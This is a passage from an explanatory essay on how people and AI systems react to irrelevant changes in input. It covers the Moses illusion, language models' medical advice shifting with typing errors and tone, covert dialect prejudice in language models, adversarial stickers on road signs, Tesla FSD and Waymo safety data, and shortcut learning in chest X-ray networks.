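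Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people in that study gave the usual answer to 52.3% of the altered questions, although they knew the relevant facts and had heard that some questions might be faulty. A second experiment reduced the errors to 26.5% by putting the wrong name at the beginning of a statement and asking people whether the statement was true. The illusion also depended on how closely the two names were related, and nobody made the error when the name was Nixon.

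Speckmann and Unkelbach's version resembles the altered medical exam because the correct response was always among the options. They gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. The students could choose the usual answer, a wrong answer, "can't say" or "don't know". The researchers told them that some questions might be unanswerable and that "can't say" was the correct response to those.

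On average, the students gave the usual answer to 9.74 of the 20 altered questions and correctly chose "can't say" for 7.88, or 39%. They wrongly chose "can't say" for only 2.12 of the 20 unaltered questions, so they seem to have understood the task. Some errors may reflect ignorance, since other students from the same population could supply the right name or term only 69.7% of the time. Offering money in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly, so lack of effort explains little of it.

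A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and, if enough of them fit, give the answer they associate with the question. Moses fits a question about an ark well enough, unlike Nixon. Partial matching could also describe the models' mistakes with the surgeon riddle.

All six models chose the right response to altered questions more often than these students did, with scores between 43% and 84%. This doesn't show that the models are more careful than people, because the students answered altered trivia questions, whereas the models answered medical questions with altered options. A fair comparison would require giving Bedi and colleagues' 68 questions to doctors. Still, the Moses illusion is a good reason not to assume that people would notice every change that a model misses.

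### Typing errors, spaces and tone in patient messages

A change that doesn't affect the medical facts should leave the advice the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether it does, using two sets of patient messages. One contained 61 cancer cases, each with a summary written by GPT-4 and a question from the patient. The other contained 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The researchers excluded conditions for which gender matters, such as ovarian and prostate cancer.

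The researchers altered each message in nine ways. One swapped the gender cues and another removed them. Two changed the tone by adding either uncertain words such as "maybe" and "kind of" or colourful ones such as "wow" and "really". The other five added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in all lower-case or all capital letters. The typing errors and extra spaces were meant to resemble messages from people with limited English or little experience of computers, and the uncertain words were meant to resemble messages from people with health anxiety.

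GPT-4, a large and a small version of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med then replied to the messages. The small Llama model also recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, whether it advised a clinic visit, and whether it advised a test or other medical resource.

A language model can give different replies to the same message, so some changes in advice would occur without any alteration. The researchers first calculated how often the advice changed:

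$$\text{shift rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[T_b^{(i)} \neq T_p^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $T_b^{(i)}$ is the advice for the original version of case $i$ and $T_p^{(i)}$ is the advice for the altered version. The term in the sum is 1 if the two pieces of advice differ and 0 if they agree. The researchers then subtracted the shift rate they got by sending the original message again. For example, if the advice changes in 10% of cases when the original message is sent again and in 17% when the message contains typing errors, the effect of the errors is 7 percentage points.

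The table shows this effect for advice about managing at home. The second column shows changes in either direction, and the third shows only changes towards staying at home. The last column shows those that were wrong according to clinicians, whose judgements were available for 60% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the cancer cases. All figures are in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

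| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed towards home | Wrongly changed towards home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 |
| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Uncertain words | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Colourful words | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Typing errors | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
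| All capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |

Every figure except the 0.96 for typing errors is statistically significant. The simple averages of the three columns are 7.7, 3.8 and 3.6, but the paper gives 7.31, 4.55 and 4.12, perhaps because it weights the cases differently. MIT News reports a rise of 7 to 9 percent in advice to stay at home, but in the paper's table, a figure of that size includes changes in both directions. The rise in advice to stay at home is about half as large.

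Advice about clinic visits and tests changed less often, usually by one to three points, but colourful words again had the largest effect.

Gourabathina and colleagues report that the models' overall accuracy did not change. If the models wrongly advised people to stay at home more often, they must therefore have made fewer errors of another kind, such as sending people to a clinic unnecessarily. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would miss this shift towards more dangerous mistakes.

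The effects also differed by gender. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Under most alterations, they were more likely to wrongly advise women against visiting a clinic. Their advice about managing at home sometimes changed more often for men, but they were still more likely to wrongly tell women to stay at home.

Removing the gender cues did not solve the problem. The researchers asked each model to guess the patient's gender from a message without such cues, and found similar gaps between patients it guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The hiring tool could likewise infer gender after developers had removed applicants' names.

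Some of the nine alterations test over-sensitivity better than others. A patient who is "maybe" short of breath has arguably given weaker evidence of a problem than one who is short of breath. Some illnesses are also more common in one sex, so a doctor may occasionally have a reason to answer differently after a gender swap. The small Llama model wrote the versions with changed tone or gender, and it may have changed more than intended. Its colourful messages were longer than the originals, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Extra spaces and capital letters, which were added by simple code, are much less open to these doubts, but they still shifted the advice in about 5 to 6 cases out of 100.

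In another experiment, the models had to diagnose cases, mostly from medical exams. Each of the seven alterations reduced accuracy, by about 7 points on average. The average fall was 7.6 points in conversations where a model acting as the doctor asked a simulated patient several questions, and 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once. The researchers nevertheless describe the problem as worse in conversations. The effect was larger than in the earlier experiment, but this seems to be because the task was different, not because of the conversation.

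### What medical students did with altered cases

In these experiments, clinicians supplied the correct answers for the original messages but did not answer the altered ones. MIT News quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, as saying that follow-up work had found models to be "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

That work is apparently *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). It compares 36 medical students, whom it calls clinicians, with four models similar to those in the first study. The students and models answered the same three yes-or-no questions, about managing at home, visiting a clinic and using medical resources. Three students judged each version of a case, and no student saw more than one version of the same case. The alterations included swapping or removing gender cues and adding uncertain or colourful words. They did not include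 typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks or capital letters, so the study provides no human comparison for the clearest tests of over-sensitivity.

The researchers measured how well the answers to the original cases predicted the answers to the altered ones, using mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of cases with answer $a$ to the original and answer $b$ to the altered version, while $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are the overall shares of those answers. The mutual information is 0 if answers to the original don't help to predict answers to the altered version. It was significantly higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changes of gender and tone affect models more than people.

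Mutual information may make the models look less stable than they are, because it can't exceed the amount of variety in the answers. The models almost never advised managing at home and almost always recommended a medical resource. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 2% of cases and never changes its answer. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. If students answer "yes" in 40% of cases and 20% of their answers change, equally often in each direction, their mutual information is 0.26 bits. The students would score as more stable, even though only their answers changed.

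The conclusion may still be right. The students were at a disadvantage too, because different students judged the original and altered versions, and they often disagreed even about the same text. Their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.2 to 0.4 on a version of kappa for several raters. But a direct count of changed answers would be better evidence than mutual information.

The researchers did count changed answers when they altered the format. They had GPT-4 play both doctor and patient in a conversation about each case and then summarise the patient's replies. This time the students changed their answers more, by about 20%. With the summaries, the students advised managing at home over 30% more often and recommended medical resources about 20% less often than with the original cases. Disagreement between students could explain some of the changed answers, but it would not shift them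 all in the same direction.

Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms. If so, the students were right to change their answers, and the models were under-sensitive in keeping theirs steady. The researchers also suggest that models may interpret text written by models better than people do. Either way, a doctor who reads an AI summary may recommend less care than one who reads the original, even if the doctor makes the decision alone.

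The students and models also disagreed before any alteration. Across the tests of gender and tone, the students advised managing at home about 37% more often than the models did. In the first study, the models wrote free replies to patients, while here they had to answer "yes" or "no" in the role of a physician. Models can behave quite differently under these two instructions, which may explain why they were cautious here although altered messages pushed them towards home care in the first study.

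Neither study tested a reasoning model, so the smaller fall on altered exam questions does not show whether reasoning also makes a model less sensitive to spaces or tone.

### The same meaning in two dialects

The wording of a message can also reveal something about the writer's background. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. They adapted the matched guise technique, a method from research on language attitudes in which people hear speakers of two dialects and judge their character.

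1. They took a text in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".
2. They paired it with a version in standard American English, beginning "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".
3. They gave a model each text separately and asked about the person who said it, for example whether that person was intelligent.
4. They compared the model's predictions for the two texts.

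The texts never mentioned race. When both texts in a pair have the same meaning, only the dialect can explain a difference in the predictions. The researchers also used pairs with different meanings. These are a less strict test but more realistic, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things. Both kinds of pair gave similar results in 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

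For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three words were among the five that Americans most often linked to African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951.

The researchers tested whether models react badly to any unusual English by trying other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts containing random errors. Neither adequately explained the stereotypes. Single features of African American English, such as "ain't" or "finna" ("about to"), were enough to evoke them, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

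### Judgements about jobs and crimes

The researchers next asked the models to match speakers with occupations. An occupation's score was positive if a model linked it more with African American English than with standard English, and negative if the reverse was true. The average over 84 occupations was −0.046, so the models were less likely to link speakers of African American English with any job. The average was negative in every model.

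The differences between occupations are more informative than the average, which is so close to zero that it is hard to translate into hiring decisions. The jobs least associated with African American English, such as psychologist, professor and economist, require a university degree. The most strongly associated jobs include cook, soldier and guard, and entertainers such as singers and comedians.

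In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were more likely to convict defendants who spoke African American English. The models also chose the death penalty significantly more often for first-degree murderers whose statements were in that dialect. These tests were artificial, since no court would decide a case from one short statement. But companies already use AI to select staff, sometimes by analysing applicants' social media posts, which may well be in dialect.

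### Overt and covert prejudice

When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more favourable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest overt stereotypes were all positive, while the strongest covert ones, which the dialect evoked, were all negative.

Developers had trained these two models with human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. The researchers found that this training widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, and that larger models also showed covert prejudice. A plausible reason for the wider gap is that raters can easily spot an insulting answer to a question about race. They are less likely to notice that a model suggests a worse job for someone who writes "I be so happy", because they would have to compare its answers to two versions of the same text.

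Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because people in the earlier studies chose adjectives for a group that the researchers had named, and could hide unacceptable opinions, whereas the models showed covert stereotypes in response to dialect alone. The human answers are more comparable to the models' overt stereotypes, which in four of the five model families were more positive than any recorded in people.

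Experiments in which people judge speakers by dialect are a better counterpart to the covert test. In one, listeners who heard a Black speaker give an alibi considered him more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when he used African American English than when he used standard English. Other studies found that landlords in mostly white areas were less likely to offer appointments to callers who sounded Black. The people and the models did different tasks, so these results can't show which were more biased.

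The dialect results show a limit of using people as the standard. A model counts as over-sensitive only if people's answers stay the same, but here people's answers often change too, and the models probably learned the prejudice from text that people wrote. The models' response is still a mistake, because dialect has no bearing on whether someone is guilty or can do a job.

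## Road signs with stickers, and roads in poor visibility

Most experiments described so far tested a network by itself. A car's driving software receives new pictures many times a second and combines the network's output with other information before it brakes or steers, so one misread picture may not change how the car drives. Researchers have used altered road signs to find out how often an error affects the driving, and regulators and insurers have examined real crashes.

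### Stickers and tape

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. They calculated the pattern much like any other adversarial example, but it had to work from different distances and angles. According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), the network misclassified the sign as intended in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. People can see the stickers but still recognize a stop sign, so the network was over-sensitive.

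The stickers targeted a classifier, which receives a picture of a sign and names it, and no car had to react to its answer. A car also needs a detector, which finds the sign in a whole street scene. The stickers did not fool the standard detectors of the time, according to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) and a later review of such attacks in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Other researchers soon made stickers that hid signs from detectors.

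In 2020, the security company McAfee published a test of a whole car. The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla* explains that McAfee's researchers put black tape on the first digit of a 35 mph sign, after looking for a change that would leave the 35 easy for people to read. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reports that the cruise control then accelerated by itself. The researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely.

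The camera came from Mobileye, a supplier that Tesla stopped using in 2016. Mobileye's newest camera did not make the same mistake, and newer Teslas apparently did not depend on reading signs, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists. But cars stay on the road for many years, and neither Tesla nor Mobileye told McAfee of any plan to fix the older system.

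*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled another production system, the sign recognition in a commercial car, in real driving. Each of these tests showed that one system could fail, but did not establish how common such failures are.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars. They listed five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which one they had left out. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

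The researchers used three published methods for making stickers that hide a sign, including the one used for the stickered stop sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they used two publicly available networks to design the stickers, relying on the fact that such attacks tend to work on other networks too. Three methods, two networks and five sign functions gave 30 combinations. They drove past the sign three times for each combination and counted the attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have.

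The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both against the same car's stop-sign function, and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for stickers tested on networks other than the one used to make them. Those rates were mostly based on individual frames or stretches of road, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. One method that had earlier fooled an unnamed production car fooled none of these four cars.

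Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars store signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still responded as if the sign were there, and dropped it only after passing the spot. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

Suppose a car has $n$ chances to detect a sign on the way towards it, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. If the car remembers any sign it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed every time, while one who wants the car to detect a fake sign has to succeed only once:

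$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds in only 0.9^10 = 35% of approaches, because it has to work all ten times. A fake sign that fools the detector 10% of the time succeeds in 65%, because it has to work only once. Memory therefore protects a car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

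In practice, a sticker's chances of success at different distances are not independent, since one that works at 20 metres may well work at 19. Memory also can't explain the differences between the cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign has it. The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, where the slow approach gives a car more time to detect a sign than it would have on a road. The results suggest that a sticker made for one network will usually fail on a given car, but the risk for the vulnerable model is higher than the average.

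### Glare, fog and dust

Cameras can fail even when nobody attacks them. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, which steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software could detect such conditions and respond appropriately, whether there had been similar crashes, and what Tesla had changed.

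By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last step before a recall, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect that the cameras were impaired, or gave no warning until immediately before impact, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In further crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

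In mid-2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and introduced a system to detect when the cameras' view was degraded. It started work on an update to that system in June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In 2024, NHTSA described the suspected defect as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. It now describes it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. The newer description makes sense for a system with a human supervisor, because the car need not drive well in fog if it hands over control in time. But the handover works only if the software detects that its pictures have become unreliable, and the images of static showed that a network's confidence is a poor guide to whether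 they have.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It requested everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", though the title alone doesn't show what the document argues. It also quoted 15 public claims, including Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asked whether they were accurate. Tesla had until 12 August to respond, and had to state for each software change whether it intended a recall.

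In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as ongoing. NHTSA had expressed concern in its documents up to July but had not concluded that the software was defective.

We can't tell from nine crashes whether FSD is worse than people in the same conditions. Low sun dazzles human drivers too, and NHTSA's documents don't give the distance that cars using FSD have covered in poor visibility or a human crash rate for comparison. The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying them all consistently.

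Teslas have also made the opposite mistake. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 models complained that their cars suddenly slowed by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed with no vehicle ahead. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that complaints increased after Tesla dropped radar, but they also increased after a recall over braking, so publicity may explain some of the complaints. Tesla updated its software, and reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in 2026. NHTSA then closed its investigation into the braking.

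Reducing either false braking or missed hazards can increase the other, since a car that brakes less readily for doubtful objects may miss more real ones. In its July letter, NHTSA asked what Tesla had done to prevent false braking in poor visibility, and whether the changes had affected how often the software missed real hazards.

### Radar, lidar, maps and repeated frames

Other sensors can detect an obstacle that a camera misses. Radar uses the echoes of radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects. Fog and dust weaken these waves much less than they weaken visible light, and glare does not affect them, but radar gives only a coarse outline and can't read a sign. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and produces a detailed three-dimensional outline. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light, though dense fog and dust can scatter the pulses. A printed pattern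 that causes errors in a camera network does not hide a solid object from radar or lidar.

Suppose a camera system misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000 and a radar system misses one in 100. If their errors are independent and the car brakes whenever either detects something, it will fail to brake for one vehicle in 100,000. In fog, the camera system might miss one vehicle in ten while the radar stays the same. Together they would then miss one in 1,000, which is a hundred times their clear-weather rate but the same as the camera alone in clear weather. The car would also brake for the false alarms of both systems, so engineers have to decide what it does when the sensors disagree.

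A car that relies only on cameras lacks this protection. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls such a car "essentially blind" in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA says more mildly that the cameras' performance "degrades significantly".

If a car's map contains the position of every permanent stop sign, the car can expect one at a junction even when stickers or a branch hide it. The map can't help it detect pedestrians or signs that workers put up after the map was made. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, plans to have human drivers map new cities before it offers rides there, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

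Repeated frames help most when errors are brief and random. If errors were independent, a network that misses a pedestrian in one frame in ten would miss them in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 times. Fog and low sun can spoil every frame for several seconds, so the network may make the same error in each one, and the extra frames help little.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

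Perception tests can identify weaknesses, but they do not measure how often a self-driving car crashes. To measure that, researchers compare its crash rate over many miles with that of human drivers. Waymo has the most evidence of this kind. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles without a human driver found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

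Waymo's latest update covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. El Español reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, or 55 fewer than expected. That works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

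The human rate depends heavily on place. The table shows injury crashes per million miles from Waymo's previous update, which has data to March 2026.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | −72% |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | −62% |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 | −79% |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 | −86% |
| All five | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

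Waymo's crash rate varies much less than the human one, so the percentage depends heavily on how the company calculates the human rate. It starts with police reports, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But even if human drivers everywhere crashed as rarely as those in Phoenix, Waymo's overall rate would still be about 65% lower than theirs.

Waymo also adds crashes not reported to the police to the human rate, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If we remove this correction, the latest human rate falls 32%, from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to serious crashes, where its advantage is even larger.

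The comparison doesn't cover motorways and barely covers snow, which rarely falls in these cities. It also doesn't match driving by time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. We can't tell which way this skews the result without knowing when Waymo's cars drive most.

Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver, who may be distracted or have an old car. Part of Waymo's advantage could therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which many new cars also have. Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its cars change safety on today's roads, so all current drivers are the right comparison group. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but someone who drives a new car soberly and carefully would need a different comparison.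 Waymo says nobody has suitable mileage data for such drivers. They would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo's.

A less obvious problem is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This lowers the injury rate even if the cars crash just as often. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle depends much less on how many people are inside, and in the data to March it was also 82% lower, so empty seats probably don't explain most of the difference.

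Independent researchers have reached similar results on fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Robotaxi companies have to report even slight contacts, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes. If the researchers had counted twice as many, Waymo's rate would be 2.56, still well below the human rate. Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but a single city's figure is uncertain because there were only 64 crashes across all the cities.

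David Harkey, the institute's president, said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, Infobae reports. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warned that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual situations.

To illustrate Koopman's point about unusual situations, suppose dense fog made up one in every 1,000 of Waymo's miles, or about 271,000 miles. At their average rate, human drivers would have about one injury crash over that distance. If Waymo's cars crashed at five times that rate in fog, they would have about five injury crashes there, out of roughly 182 in Waymo's record, and the overall rate would still look excellent. Sticker attacks would be even harder to find in crash data, because they may never have happened on the roads where Waymo drives.

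Crash rates are therefore better evidence about ordinary driving, and tests of perception are better for fog, altered signs and other rare conditions. Both apply only to the system they were measured on. Waymo's record comes from cars with cameras, radar and lidar in cities the company has mapped, so we can't use it to judge how safely a Tesla, which relies on cameras alone and a driver who may be slow to take over, drives into low sun.

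## Chest X-rays and cues that radiologists do not use

A medical network's test score may hold only at the hospitals that supplied its training images. X-rays contain traces of where and how staff took them, such as the style of a marker or the make of the scanner. Radiologists ignore these traces, but a network can use them if they predict the diagnosis, and so score well without detecting much disease.

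### Pneumonia models and the hospital an X-ray came from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained CNNs to detect signs of pneumonia using X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

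The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum, for a perfect network, is 1.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
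|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse on X-rays from the other. Their scores on X-rays from Indiana were not significantly lower than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

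The network trained at both hospitals scored 0.931 on their X-rays mixed together, although it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's X-rays separately. The mixed test was easier because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. At those rates, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other X-rays did. Suppose a program ignores the picture and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one. It ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from NIH. If both are from the same hospital, it has a tie, which counts as half:

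$$\text{AUC} = 0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured a score of 0.861 for a program of this kind, higher than any network achieved at a single hospital, even though the program can't detect pneumonia.

To use this shortcut, a network must be able to recognise the hospital from the X-ray. A CNN trained to do so was right for 99.95% of the X-rays from NIH, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Cropping out the tokens would not have stopped a network from identifying the hospital, because many other parts of the image were also sufficient. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital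 with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect that this was possible because of subtle differences in how the hospitals took, processed or compressed the images.

A network that can recognise the hospital doesn't necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

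| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals mixed | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates at the two training hospitals were equal, recognising the hospital did not help the network predict pneumonia, and it did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on the mixed test, but they did not improve in Indiana. Their scores there even seem to fall, although the small number of cases makes the size of the fall uncertain.

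The experiment is good evidence for a shortcut in networks trained on both hospitals. It doesn't explain why networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other, since they could not have learned to use differences between the hospitals. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the task differed somewhat between the hospitals. Training on both may also have had a real benefit, because the combined network scored highest of the three in Indiana.

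Training and using a network at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another CNN distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a network could use the type of scanner to help predict pneumonia.

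### COVID-19 models trained on two collections

In 2020, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported excellent results. They often took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. A network could then predict the diagnosis perfectly from any feature that always differed between the collections.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained CNNs in the same way to study the effect. Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 NIH X-rays of people without the disease. The second dataset was meant to be more uniform. Its 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others all came from the region around Valencia, Spain, though from different periods and partly different hospitals.

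DeGrave and colleagues report that the network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish ones. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. The AUC of the network trained on the Spanish dataset fell from 0.995 on its own dataset to 0.70 on the first. Taking all the X-rays from one region evidently did not prevent the problem.

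The researchers considered other reasons for the fall. Simpler networks, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, had the same problem. The fall might also have occurred because the published X-rays showed unusually clear cases, while many of the infected Spanish patients had no visible signs of the disease. But performance still fell when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

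They then made saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributes to the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, so the network may have learned some real signs of disease. The maps also highlighted the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the left-right markers and arrows drawn on published images. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

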